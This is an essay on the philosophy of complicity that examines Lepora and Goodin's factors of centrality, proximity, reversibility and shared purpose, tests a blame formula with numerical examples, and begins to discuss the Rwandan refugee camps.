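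The ratio can give the same result, even though it contains no term for size. Suppose that each friend, when deciding not to pay, thinks that each of the others will pay with probability one half. The other three can pay or not pay in eight equally likely combinations. If a friend who owes $500 doesn't pay, Joe falls short in five of them, and the $500 would have saved him in four of those five, so the centrality is 0.8. If a friend who owes $300 doesn't pay, Joe falls short in four combinations, and the $300 would have saved him in two, so the centrality is 0.5.

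But when a wrong needs every contribution, the ratio doesn't depend on their size. Demirtas describes a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy has seven gallons, Timmy has three and nobody else has any. Demirtas thinks Suzy contributes more, but both are definitely essential, so the ratio is 1 for each. If they were filling the tank to drown someone, it isn't obvious that Suzy would deserve more blame, since Timmy could have prevented the drowning just as easily by keeping his three gallons.

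The size of a contribution matters much more when a larger one makes the wrong worse. Baron and colleagues discuss Sartorio's example of several people who each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid pollutes the water, while all but a drop of another's evaporates. Baron and colleagues point out that we can blame the first person more for causing more pollution, without saying that he was more of a cause. Lepora and Goodin would add that the two people must have been able to foresee the difference. But even if they could, the ratio doesn't reflect it, because each person is definitely essential to the pollution from his own liquid.

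One repair would be to multiply an act's centrality by the amount of harm at stake. Someone who was definitely essential to ten deaths would then score ten times as high as someone who was definitely essential to one, as long as we did not count the ten deaths again when assessing how bad the principal wrongdoing was. Lepora and Goodin seem to see the need for something like this. When they discuss the refugee camps, they list making more of a difference as a way for a contribution to be stronger, separately from being more central.

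The ratio also doesn't measure how likely the wrong is, because it compares only the ways the wrong could happen. Suppose one supplier sells an indispensable part for a bomb with a 1 percent chance of going off, and another sells an indispensable part for a bomb with a 90 percent chance. Both sales have a centrality of 1, although the second puts people in far more danger. Lepora and Goodin deal with some of this difference under proximity, which is lower when more choices and chance events still lie between a contribution and the wrong.

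## Proximity and reversibility: distance from the wrong and whether the act can be undone

A bomb part is less likely to kill anybody if the buyer still has to find explosives, choose a target and go through with the attack. Lepora and Goodin would say that selling it to him has low *proximity*. By this they mean the act's place in the chain of causes leading to the wrong, not its physical location. The more "chance and choice nodes" lie ahead, the less certain the act is to end in the wrong, and the less responsible they hold the person who did it. A chance node might be a faulty fuse, and a choice node is a point at which somebody could decide not to go on. These nodes reduce the person's responsibility even when the plan can't succeed without their help.

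An act can be close to a wrong in this sense even when it is distant in time and place. Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, defends a theory of helping wrongdoers that he takes from Catholic moral theology. He imagines Victor setting up a roadblock so that William, a terrorist, can plant a bomb. Victor may do this weeks beforehand and far away, but his help is still highly proximate if conditions are calm and William has only to put the last pieces in place.

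Reagle illustrates proximity by comparing the person who fires an assassin's rifle with the person who procured it. The example is slightly unfortunate because firing the rifle is the killing itself. A better one would compare two contributors, such as a dealer who sold the rifle before the day of the killing and a porter who carried it up to the roof that day. The comparison matters because, as Oderberg points out, an act is proximate or remote only relative to another. Giving a patient an anaesthetic is more remote from the surgery than handing the surgeon a scalpel, but more proximate than bringing the patient a meal the night before.

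### A chain with three steps left

Suppose a locksmith copies a house key for a man who has said he wants to burgle the house. For the burglary to happen, the man must still decide to go through with it, the family must go away for the weekend, and the alarm must fail. If each of these has a probability of 0.5, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance that copying the key ends in a burglary is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight.

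By Saturday night the man has made up his mind and the family has left. A neighbour, who also knows the plan, unlocks the gate for him. Only the alarm could still stop him, so unlocking the gate has a one in two chance of leading to a burglary. If the burglar needed both the key and the unlocked gate, both acts have a centrality of 1 but differ in proximity.

The number of steps is a poor guide to certainty. If ten steps must each go ahead and each has a probability of 0.99, the chance of the wrong is about 90 percent, while a single step with a probability of 0.1 leaves only a 10 percent chance. The count also depends on how finely we divide events, since we could treat the burglar's drive to the house as one choice or as a new choice at every junction. Lepora and Goodin's own reason for caring about proximity therefore supports estimating probabilities more than counting steps.

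The person who acts earlier can create the greater risk. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, gives figures that we can illustrate with a loaded gun that somebody leaves in a bar. There is a 95 percent chance that an excellent shot will pick it up, and he would kill his enemy 95 times out of 100. There is a 5 percent chance that a hopeless shot will pick it up instead, and he would succeed 5 times out of 100. Leaving the gun there therefore creates a 90.5 percent chance of a death. If the hopeless shot finds it, his decision to fire creates only a 5 percent chance of one.

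### Does proximity count probability twice?

If distance matters only because it makes the wrong less likely, we could leave proximity out and ask how likely the act is to lead to the wrong. Lepora and Millum did roughly this in their paper on doctors and torture. They measured assistance by the causal contribution a person could expect to make, with no separate factor for distance.

The later framework avoids counting the same thing twice if we use proximity to supply the probability of the wrong, which centrality leaves out. Multiplying the two then gives the amount by which the act raises the chance of the wrong. For the locksmith this is 1 × 0.125. If there had been a 0.9 chance that another locksmith would have copied the key, centrality on the "would it have happened anyway" reading would be 0.1, and copying the key would raise the chance of a burglary by 0.1 × 0.125, or one in eighty.

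If we then reduce the locksmith's blame further because he acted early, we count the same facts twice. Acting early is probably part of the reason his centrality is low. If he refuses a month beforehand, the burglar has time to go elsewhere, whereas a neighbour who keeps the gate locked on the night may well stop the burglary. Acting early is also why the chance of a burglary was only one in eight when he copied the key.

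Proximity is therefore a useful addition to centrality if we treat it as a measure of how likely the wrong is. Anyone who gives it further moral weight needs another reason why distance matters.

### When somebody else decides

One possible reason is that another person freely chooses to commit the wrong. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described such a principle in English and American law. As Bazargan-Forward quotes them, a "free, deliberate and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility for the harm, as long as the two are not acting together and the second means to cause the harm or recklessly risks it. The criminal law can still punish a knowing helper, but under its separate rules on accomplices.

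This gives a different result from Lepora and Goodin's account when the wrongdoer is certain to act. Suppose a dealer sells a rifle to a fanatic who is certain to use it. The dealer deserves somewhat less blame if the fanatic's free choice matters in itself, but not if it matters only because he might change his mind.

The law does need to limit how far responsibility extends along a chain of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, so a woman has a child who later murders somebody. Nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder. But Lepora and Goodin can reach the same conclusion without a special rule about free choices, because the doctor could not have foreseen the murder and one more birth hardly makes a murder more likely.

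A fairer test keeps the probability fixed. A farmer who leaves a drum of weedkiller beside a village well might run a one in ten risk that a storm will tip it in, or the same risk that a spiteful neighbour will. Many people would blame the farmer less if the neighbour did it. Bazargan-Forward reports that Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, thought this way of assigning blame was ingrained in us but found its origin "a bit mysterious".

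Gardner denies that the neighbour's free will makes any causal difference. In his case of the woman and the hitman, the chance that the hitman will change his mind is causally like the chance that the wind will change after she has thrown a ball. The hitman's choice makes him the only killer, but it doesn't break the connection between the woman and the death.

This seems the better view, at least for somebody deciding what to do. The villagers are in the same danger either way, and the farmer has just as strong a reason to move the drum. Unlike a storm, the neighbour would be guilty of something, but that need not reduce the farmer's guilt, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among people.

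Bazargan-Forward thinks that probability is "only part of the story", and his account of the rest supports the same conclusion. An employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks somebody's property. The vandal wrongs the owner, and also wrongs the employee by using the employee's mistake for an end the employee rejects and making him liable to pay for the damage. If the employee had forgotten the parking brake and the wind had pushed the bulldozer back, nobody would have wronged him. So a free choice can make the vandal's conduct worse than the risk alone would suggest, but it doesn't make leaving the keys any better.

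### Proximate and remote cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have their own distinction between proximate and remote help. They first ask whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and if so they condemn the help outright. Otherwise they ask whether the helper joins in the wrongful act itself (immediate cooperation) or only supplies means or conditions for it (mediate cooperation). *Cooperation with Past Evil* (MoMinee and Bellocq, 2023) quotes the theologian Livio Melina's test, that cooperation is mediate when the wrongdoer must make a further decision before acting.

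Mediate cooperation ranges from proximate to remote. In an example MoMinee and Bellocq develop, a man buys wine to get drunk, which they regard as wrong. A shopkeeper who knows the man's purpose and sells him the wine cooperates proximately. The woman who stocks the shelves, the grape-picker and the lorry driver cooperate remotely. If the shopkeeper opened the bottle and handed it to him to drink on the spot, the cooperation would be immediate.

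This resembles Lepora and Goodin's causal chain, except that distance here isn't always a matter of uncertainty. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Cooperation with Moral Evil* (2013) classes a technician who takes an abortion pill to a patient's room as a proximate cooperator, and a janitor who cleans a laboratory where in vitro fertilisation takes place as a remote one. The Center considers both procedures immoral. The janitor knows that the fertilisation will go ahead, so uncertainty can't explain why his part is slight. Lepora and Goodin could attribute this to low centrality, since the laboratory would soon find another cleaner. But the Center lists causal distance separately from how much the wrong depends on the help, so it presumably means something more by distance than low centrality.

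Oderberg's discussion of *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case, suggests what that might be. The owners of a company objected to providing health insurance that covered contraceptives they believed could destroy embryos. The government replied that the connection was too weak, because an employee would still have to choose to use the contraceptives. Oderberg takes the owners' belief for granted and calls their part relatively proximate despite that choice, because they would be paying for specific, identifiable behaviour, whereas a taxpayer's money goes into a general fund.

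Contributions differ in how closely they fit a particular wrong, and neither centrality nor probability captures this difference. But it may have less to do with distance than with purpose, because it is harder to give an innocent reason for supplying something useful only for the wrong.

### Acts that lock in what follows

*Reversibility* is how far people can still undo the effects of a contribution before the wrong occurs. This is separate from whether anyone can undo the wrong itself. A man who has lent a gun to a would-be murderer may be able to get it back before the murder, even though nobody could undo the murder afterwards.

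Lepora and Goodin think that an irreversible act can strongly influence a distant wrong, because it may lock in a series of later acts that lead there. Suppose a landlord is considering illegally forcing out his tenants. He would have to cut off their heating, then threaten them, then change the locks, and at each stage there is an even chance that he will stop. An accountant who knows this arranges a loan for him, on terms that neither of them can change, which he can repay only if the building is empty by spring. The landlord still has to decide on every step, but he will now be ruined if he stops. If the loan raises the probability of each step from 0.5 to 0.9, it raises the chance that the tenants lose their homes from about 13 percent to about 73 percent. Counting the steps would not reveal this difference, because there are three with or without the loan.

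Lepora and Goodin describe something similar in the Rwandan refugee camps, where militias and civilians were practically impossible to separate once both had settled in.

In the landlord's case, lock-in matters because it makes the later steps more likely, so a careful estimate of probability would already include it. Counting it again would be the same mistake as reducing the locksmith's blame a second time. Reversibility adds something when the estimate may be wrong, as is usually the case. If the accountant had believed that the landlord would probably just offer the tenants money to leave, and then heard in January that he had cut off the heating, it would be too late to withdraw the loan. Someone who had only lent the landlord a van could still ask for it back.

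### The photo and the password

Of two contributions to a wrong, one can be closer to it and the other harder to undo. A boy tells his friends that he wants to humiliate a girl at his school by showing everybody an embarrassing photo of her. Tom has the photo and emails it to the boy. Months later, Anna lends the boy the password to an account that can post on the school's noticeboard.

Sending the photo is far from the wrong, because the boy still has to decide to use it, find somewhere to post it and choose a time when no teacher will notice. It is also irreversible, since Tom can't recall the copies, just as a company can't recall the weights of an AI model after publishing them. Lending the password is much closer to the wrong, but Anna can change it in a minute.

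Suppose that each of the three steps after Tom's email has a probability of 0.5 in any school term, so the chance that the boy posts the photo that term is one in eight. After Anna lends the password, there is a 0.5 chance that he will try to post it that evening and a 0.8 chance that she will change her mind and reset the password first, so the chance that he posts it is one in ten. These risks are similar, but after Tom's email the boy will still have the photo next term. With a one in eight chance each term, the probability that he posts it within six terms is about 55 percent.

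On these figures Tom did the worse thing. But if Anna remembers the password at nine o'clock and goes to bed without changing it, the chance of the wrong that evening is back to one in two, and she has passed up an easy opportunity to prevent it. It would then be reasonable to blame her more than Tom, since being able to undo an act counts in someone's favour only while they are prepared to undo it.

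Lepora and Goodin don't say how to weigh closeness against irreversibility. They say that more central, more proximate and more irreversible acts are stronger contributions, other things being equal, but warn that other things rarely are equal and that the factors may interact. In their précis of *On Complicity and Compromise*, they also mention how frequent a contribution is, again without giving it a weight. So their framework firmly ranks two acts only when one is at least as serious as the other in every respect, which isn't true of Tom's and Anna's acts. We can get further by asking how much each act raises the chance of the wrong over the whole period in which it might happen, but Lepora and Goodin don't propose this repair themselves.

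Oderberg has the same difficulty with his own factors. He concludes that the owners of Hobby Lobby, given their beliefs, should not have provided the insurance, even though employees could easily have got contraceptives in other ways. He thinks the gravity of the wrong and the owners' closeness to it outweighed the easy availability of contraceptives. He gives no rule for weighing these factors, and advises people in doubt to take the safer course.

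### Approval after the event

A policeman beats a prisoner, and the next morning his sergeant congratulates him. The praise can't have helped cause that beating, but it may make the policeman readier to beat the next prisoner and lead his colleagues to believe that nobody will object. Lepora and Goodin include timing among their dimensions because of cases like this.

Gardner thinks we should give up the idea of complicity after the fact. In his review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers somebody who covers up for a wrongdoer. This person is too late to contribute to the original wrong, and can at most contribute to a second wrong that the wrongdoer hasn't finished committing, such as evading justice. Gardner would call this complicity before the fact in the second wrong, and he dismisses describing it as complicity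 after the fact as "a lawyer's confusion".

This does little to undermine Lepora and Goodin's view of the sergeant, since they too would judge him by the beatings still to come. But it suggests that timing needn't be a separate dimension, because we can grade the congratulations as an ordinary contribution to the next beating, with its own centrality and proximity. Gardner's wording also helps us avoid exaggerating the charge. Someone who hides a murderer's gun helps him escape justice, which is serious but less serious than murder. If the murderer kills for a living, hiding the gun may also contribute to his next murder, which would make the charge much more serious.

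Profiting from a past wrong is harder to classify. Gardner mentions multinational companies that benefit from cheap infrastructure that a country built with slave labour. He allows that they may be compounding the wrong, and that this can be called a kind of complicity, though doing so is sometimes misleading. In *Appropriation of Evil*, Kaveny (2000) proposes a separate category for people who make use of someone else's wrongdoing, and replies to the objection that such cases raise a moral problem only when they are cases of cooperation.

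Catholic writers returned to this question over Covid-19 vaccines connected to aborted fetuses. Some agreed with the Church that people could take the vaccines, but denied that doing so was a matter of cooperation, because they held that nobody can cooperate with an evil that is already complete. MoMinee and Bellocq argue that people can, by failing to denounce the evil when they have a duty to. One of their examples is a person who knowingly accepts payment in counterfeit notes and so fails to denounce the forger. Lepora and Goodin would also need to know whether the forger is still printing before calling that person complicit, because every person willing to take the notes gives him a reason to print more.

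## Shared purpose and the formula that combines the factors

Two shoppers each find a forged note in their change and say nothing. One can't face an argument with the shopkeeper. The other hates the central bank and is delighted that somebody is cheating it. They may help the forger equally, but most of us would think worse of the delighted one. Lepora and Goodin account for this by grading people's attitude to a wrong, and to the plan behind it, as well as their part in it.

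### Making a plan and following one

A *plan-maker* helps form the wrongful plan, while a *plan-taker* only follows it. Lepora and Goodin describe two nuclear scientists, a plan-maker who helps draw up the plan for the bomb and a plan-taker who works on it for the pay. We can call them the planner and the technician.

This doesn't settle whether the planner or the technician contributes more. Lepora and Goodin point out that a plan-taker may be essential to carrying out the plan. If the technician is the only person in the country who can machine the core of the bomb, while several physicists could have done the planner's job, the project depends more on him. The planner, however, influences everyone else's work. She might choose a design that the country can build in two years instead of ten.

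The distinction between plan-makers and plan-takers also doesn't settle which of them cares more about the bomb, because a plan-maker can be half-hearted. Lepora and Goodin describe most of the French collaborators of the Vichy period as plan-takers, because they followed Hitler's plan without really affecting its content, but some of them followed it with enthusiasm.

Plan-takers also differ in how they follow a plan. Suppose the technician notices that a casing made to the specification will crack. If he has *adopted* the plan, he will report the fault and suggest a fix, and he and the metallurgists will monitor each other's work. If he merely *accepts* the plan, he will make the casing exactly as specified and let it crack. If he only *complies*, he would rather have nothing to do with the project, and he might work as slowly as he can get away with. Lepora and Goodin mention grudging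 acceptance and reluctant compliance together, and compare them to paying a price that you resent. Reagle treats complying as a separate and lower step.

These differences can affect whether the wrong succeeds, since a project may never produce a bomb if many of its workers let casings crack. That is presumably why Reagle counts planning role and responsiveness to the plan as parts of a person's contribution, alongside centrality, proximity and reversibility. But Lepora and Goodin think someone's stance towards the plan matters "both causally and evaluatively", because it is also evidence of their attitude to the wrong. We can use the technician's report about the casing in both ways without counting it twice, as long as we ask separately how much likelier it made a working bomb and whether it shows that he wanted one.

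In ordinary life, it is hard to distinguish accepting a plan from having nothing to do with it. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, applies the framework to people who buy goods from sweatshops. Brock first suggests that thoughtful shoppers may not be collaborators, because they reject the exploitative part of the manufacturer's plan, but later compares them with a taxi driver who knowingly drives bank robbers away for a share of the money, and thinks that they do seem to collaborate to some extent. The first answer seems better. A shopper who would just as happily buy the same shirt from a decent factory is not guided by the manufacturer's plan, even if the purchase helps it along. Brock has other reasons for calling shoppers complicit, so that conclusion depends little on whether they count as collaborators.

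### How far someone shares a purpose

A person can follow a plan eagerly without sharing its purpose. The technician might report the faulty casing out of pride in his work and not care whether anybody ever uses the bomb.

Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with three versions of a doctor who prescribes drugs that a wife will use to keep her husband asleep. If the doctor is her lover, he shares her purpose. If he is a stranger who hopes to use the husband in his research, he needs the husband to take the drug, so he shares her means but not her purpose. If he does it only for a huge fee, he doesn't share her purpose either, and would be glad if she lost the prescription and had to pay him for another. He is complicit in all three versions, but his complicity is worst when he is her lover.

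The lost prescription suggests a rough test of shared purpose, which is how the helper would feel if the wrongdoing failed. The test is rough because a doctor who was paid only if the husband slept through the night would also want the plan to work, even if he didn't share its purpose.

According to Reagle, how far a purpose is shared depends on how much the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the helper holds the shared aims, and how far those aims guide what the helper does. A person can score high on one and low on another. For example, someone might agree with every aim of a terrorist group, but only mildly, and rent its members a flat because it was empty rather than to advance those aims.

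Guidance is the hardest of these to judge, because people often have several reasons for one act. Suppose the technician wants his country to have the bomb and also wants the money, and either motive alone would have led him to do the same work. Lepora and Goodin say that in such a case the helper shares a purpose with the wrongdoer but hasn't clearly acted from it. This is one of their reasons for treating shared purpose as a matter of degree. We can sometimes learn more from occasions when the two motives would lead to different behaviour, such as when he has the chance to stay late without pay.

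How much their aims overlap also depends on how we describe the wrongdoer's aim. A government might want to win a war by destroying a city, while the planner wants to win it by exploding the bomb over an empty island as a warning. She shares the government's ultimate aim but rejects its way of achieving it. If the wrong is destroying the city, it seems fairer to compare her aims with the government's aim of destroying it. Otherwise everybody who hoped to win the war would share the wrongdoer's purpose.

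### When a contributor is responsible

Before we can blame someone for contributing, we have to establish that they are responsible for it. Lepora and Goodin set three conditions:

- The contribution was voluntary.
- The contributor knew that the act could contribute to what someone else was doing.
- The contributor knew that what the other person was doing was wrong.

Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge in both of the last two. Lepora and Goodin say people are culpable for not knowing something if they could have found it out and should have spent the time and effort to do so. If nobody in the contributor's position could have found it out, it makes no sense to say the contributor should have known.

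The definition doesn't settle the harder question of how much effort people should make. Brock leaves open whether a shopper should suspect deception when a product is marked "Made in the USA" but sweatshops abroad made every part of it. Brock does assume that reasonable shoppers know enough about the world to realise that sweatshops make many of the things they buy from large chains. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, points out that almost no shopper knows how a particular shirt was made or how many sales will prompt the shop to reorder. A frequent shopper can still expect that some of their purchases will help to cause an injustice. This seems enough for knowledge of a possible contribution, although Lawford-Smith adds that the chance may be too small, or the injustice too minor, to make any single purchase wrong.

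Lepora and Goodin do not make wanting the wrong to happen a condition of complicity, because they think the wrongdoer's purpose taints any knowing help, such as handing Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill a man. They also answer the worry that this blames people for something unintentional. Someone who signs a cheque for a man who will spend it on weapons intends to sign the cheque and foresees what will follow. Christopher Kutz, by contrast, bases his account of complicity on the intention to take part in a joint act. Philippe Calain (2016), in *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, calls their decision to leave shared purpose out of the definition perhaps controversial but convincing.

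### The four inputs and the formula

Lepora and Goodin make pro tanto blame a function of four factors: the badness of the principal wrongdoing, the contributor's responsibility, the extent of the contribution, and the extent of the shared purpose.

Lepora and Goodin illustrate badness with a scientist who sells the same essential part of an atomic bomb to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its bomb on thousands of civilians. They conclude that the sale to the government that bombed the civilians was worse, other things being equal. Because they insist on foresight, they must be assuming that the scientist could have told the two buyers apart. If he couldn't have, he deserves the same blame for both sales.

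Badness here means how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. In another of Lepora and Goodin's cases, a man named Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's killing the woman is worse than Sam's inducing him to do it. But Jim acted under duress, which excuses him, and Sam did not, so Sam is more to blame. Lepora and Goodin think the law goes wrong when it ties the helper's guilt directly to the principal's, and that each person's blame should instead be tied to the wrong itself.

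A contributor's blame therefore still rises with the gravity of what another person decides to do. In his comments on the book, Peter French finds it troubling to use complicity to make one person morally accountable for another's acts and their consequences. The other inputs to Lepora and Goodin's formula partly answer this worry. The scientist answers for the bombing only as far as he contributed to it and knew, or should have known, what his buyer would do, and he doesn't take on the buyer's guilt.

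Having introduced the formula in this general form, as a function of four inputs, the book's sixth chapter goes on to explain each of them. Reagle restates the formula as a sum:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

We can call the first bracket the contribution term and the second the purpose term. The formula fits Lepora and Goodin's account in two ways. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose can still score above zero through the contribution term. And because responsibility multiplies both terms, someone with no responsibility scores zero, however much they contributed. In Lepora and Goodin's account, failing any one of the three conditions removes responsibility completely.

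Suppose a gang robs a bank, and we give the robbery a badness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A guard recognises the gang and could press the alarm, but he wants a quiet life and does nothing. He doesn't care whether they succeed. An admirer of the gang, who isn't a member and plays no part in the robbery itself, tells them which streets the police seldom patrol because he would love to see the bank lose its money. Both men are fully responsible, so each has a responsibility score of 1. The guard's contribution is 0.5 and the admirer's is 0.2, and the admirer's shared purpose is 0.5.

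- The guard scores (1 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.40.
- The admirer scores (1 × 0.8 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.66.
- The teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has a responsibility of 0, so she scores 0.

The admirer scores well above the guard, although he contributed less than half as much. If we think this exaggerates the importance of what people want, we can multiply the purpose term by 0.4. The guard still scores 0.40, but the admirer falls to 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, so the guard becomes more blameworthy. The order changes at a weight of 0.48.

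### Testing the sum

The sum doesn't specify whether shared purpose should have a weight of 1, 0.4 or something else. Reagle sets the greatest possible contribution at 1 but writes the greatest possible shared purpose only as "max". If that maximum is 10, blame depends almost entirely on shared purpose, but if it is 0.1, shared purpose hardly matters.

The purpose term also does not depend on how bad the wrong is. Suppose that the scientist who sold the bomb parts fully shared both governments' purposes, and that the bombing has a badness of 0.9 and the ocean test 0.1. With a contribution of 1 each time, he scores 1.9 for the bombing and 1.1 for the test. If he had shared neither purpose, he would have scored 0.9 and 0.1. Sharing them adds 1 in each case, so according to the sum, fully supporting an ocean test is exactly as bad as fully supporting the killing of thousands of people. This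 is hard to accept, and hard to reconcile with Lepora and Goodin's own claim that the badness of contributing to a wrong derives from the badness of that wrong.

The formula also lets a tiny contribution add too much blame. The clerk's brother, who silently wished a gang luck, contributed nothing and so got no blame. Suppose he now lends the gang a pencil to draw a map, and we give this a contribution of 0.001 and a shared purpose of 1. In a robbery with a badness of 0.8, he scores 1.0008. A locksmith who knowingly makes the gang the one key they can't do without, but doesn't care what happens to the bank, scores 0.8. Lending the pencil raises the brother's blame from nothing to more than the locksmith's, though his character was no better before he lent it.

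Both faults have possible repairs. We could multiply shared purpose by badness as well, so blame equals responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose). Or we could let shared purpose increase the blame for a contribution without adding any blame of its own, so blame equals responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose). The table gives the scores for the guard and the admirer under each rule. The last two columns give the scores if the gang steals only a box of pens, a wrong with a badness of 0.1, and everything else stays the same.

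| Rule | Guard, robbery | Admirer, robbery | Guard, pens | Admirer, pens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle's sum | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Reagle's sum, with purpose weighted at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Badness multiplies contribution plus purpose | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Purpose only increases the blame for contributing | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

All four rules calculate blame from the same four inputs, but they give different answers about who is more to blame. Weighting purpose at 0.4 has an especially odd result, because it makes the guard more to blame than the admirer if they help with a robbery but less to blame if they help steal some pens.

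The last rule seems the closest to Lepora and Goodin's general idea that complicity is a contribution to a wrong. It also resolves the pencil example, since the brother's score falls to 0.0016. But it too depends on an arbitrary number. A shared purpose can at most double someone's blame, and nobody has explained why the limit should be double rather than triple.

These problems arise because the factors have no common unit. We can express centrality as a ratio of probabilities, and we might measure badness by the number of people hurt, but there is no obvious way to say how many people hurt are equivalent to wanting the wrong to happen. Some other formal accounts of blame avoid this by using fewer kinds of quantity. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines degrees of blameworthiness relative to the probabilities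 an agent gives to different accounts of how causes work and a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. Probabilities and utilities combine naturally into an expected value. Somebody still has to decide how bad each outcome is, but they don't then need a separate rule for weighing outcomes against chances.

Responsibility raises a similar question on a smaller scale. Lepora and Goodin allow that it may come in degrees, and Reagle makes it a function of the three conditions without saying which function. Suppose a driver is under some pressure and only half suspects what he is helping with, but knows it would be wrong. We score him 0.5 for voluntariness, 0.5 for knowledge of contributing and 1 for knowledge of wrongness. If we multiply the scores, his responsibility is 0.25. If we take the lowest, it is 0.5, and his total blame doubles. Both methods give zero when any condition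 scores zero.

The four inputs leave out at least one thing that affects blame. Lepora and Goodin say elsewhere in the book that a special duty makes a failure worse. Many people on a crowded beach might be to blame for not saving a drowning swimmer, but the lifeguard is more to blame than the rest. Similarly, a customer who could have reached the bank's alarm might score the same as the guard on all four inputs, but most of us would still blame the guard more, since pressing the alarm was his job.

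None of this would matter much if people used the formula only as a reminder of what to ask. The book's description at the bookseller Wildy calls the formula a "decision heuristic", or rule of thumb. Slim notes the book's "penchant for formulas" and finds the eventual framework "a bit clunky", but thinks it will help people work through their situation and options. That seems fair. The multiplication correctly implies that a coerced contributor bears no blame, and the four inputs are a good list of what to find out about someone, but the decimals add no information beyond the judgements we put in.

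### Ranking people without weights

Some comparisons don't need the missing numbers. If one person scores at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, that person is more to blame under any reasonable way of combining the factors. The only exception is when neither is responsible, in which case both score zero.

Suppose a former cashier tells the gang when the vault will be open. Her contribution is 0.5, the same as the guard's and higher than the admirer's. Her shared purpose is also 0.5, the same as the admirer's and higher than the guard's. She is therefore more to blame than either of them under all four rules in the table. We can tell this from who is higher on each factor, without using the decimals.

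The method works best among people involved in the same wrong. Badness is then the same for everyone, and if they are all fully responsible, the comparison depends only on contribution and shared purpose. Contribution can still be hard to compare, as with Tom's photo and Anna's password, where one act was closer to the wrong and the other was harder to undo. Many pairs will fail the test, as the guard and the admirer do.

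We can sometimes rank such a pair with only a rough idea of the weights. Under Reagle's sum, the guard is worse than the admirer as long as the weight on purpose is below 0.48, so two people who set it at 0.1 and 0.3 can still agree about the guard. If the admirer were only faintly pleased by the robbery, with a shared purpose of 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 2.4 for him to be worse than the guard, and hardly anyone would set it that high. When the order changes within the range of weights that sensible people might defend, it is better to say that the framework doesn't rank the pair.

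Even ranking without weights depends on the moral assumption that sharing a wrongdoer's purpose makes a contributor worse. Lepora and Goodin take this view, but some cases count against it. One man might help to bomb a city because he sincerely believes that it will end a terrible war, while another gives the same help for money and doesn't care who dies. Many people would think worse of the second man, although only the first shares the bombers' purpose. Perhaps the first man shares the aim of ending the war, which isn't wrongful in itself, and neither man wants the deaths. The two men would then not differ in shared purpose, but that wouldn't explain why the second seems worse. Indifference to people's lives seems to be a separate fault, which the four factors don't include.

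Ranking complicit acts also doesn't settle how much complicity is acceptable. We might know that the cashier is worse than the guard and still not know whether the bank should sack either of them. Steven Ratner, considering what the book implies for international law, regards some of that law as the result of states deciding how much complicity they will tolerate, from others or from themselves. One of his examples is the rule against expelling refugees to a state that will persecute them. Another, closer to Lepora's own work, is that Red Cross delegates sometimes learn of torture in a prison after promising to keep what they see there confidential. Grading their silence might help them think about it, but somebody still has to decide how much silence is acceptable in return for access to the prison.

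Lepora and Goodin answered French and Ratner in a single 2016 reply, also called *On Complicity and Compromise*. They found both sets of comments helpful but had "bones to pick", and they focused mostly on developing their own view further. Its subjects include how institutions should respond to complicity and whether to judge acts in advance or in hindsight.

### Moral gravity

The formula leaves out any good a contribution does because Lepora and Goodin weigh that separately. But they don't think the resulting balance is all that matters.

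Suppose a militia offers to release four hostages for money, and the government knows the militia will use the money to kill two other people. If we count only lives, paying does 4 units of good and 2 of bad, for a balance of +2. If the militia instead offers to release 1,002 hostages and will use the money to kill 1,000 people, the balance is still +2. Lepora and Goodin compare these two sums, without the hostage example, when they discuss compromise, in which people give up something that matters to them in principle to secure something that matters more. They say that anyone who sees no difference between the two is missing something "of very great moral importance", which they call the *moral gravity* of the situation.

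If a balance of +2 is a good enough reason to make one payment, it may be a good enough reason to make the other, as someone who thinks only about results could argue. But the minister who signs the larger payment has helped to kill a thousand people, and has to be able to explain to their families why it was worth it. The larger payment is also much easier to get wrong. If the minister has underestimated the killings by 1 percent, ten more people will die and the balance will be −8.

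## The framework applied to refugee camps and to doctors treating torture victims

Lepora and Goodin apply their framework to two problems from humanitarian medicine. In one, aid organisations feed refugees who live under the control of killers. In the other, a doctor treats a prisoner whose jailers will torture him again once he is well enough. The helpers in both cases hate the wrong they may be furthering, so most of the argument is about how much they contribute to it and whether the good they do justifies that contribution.

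### Who did what in the camps

In 1994 Hutu extremists in and around Rwanda's government organised a genocide that killed between 800,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army then seized power, and many of the perpetrators fled to Zaire, Tanzania and Burundi, taking hundreds of thousands of civilians with them. Some of these civilians left under threat, while others obeyed official propaganda or feared reprisals, according to *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, a history for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) (Binet, 2026).

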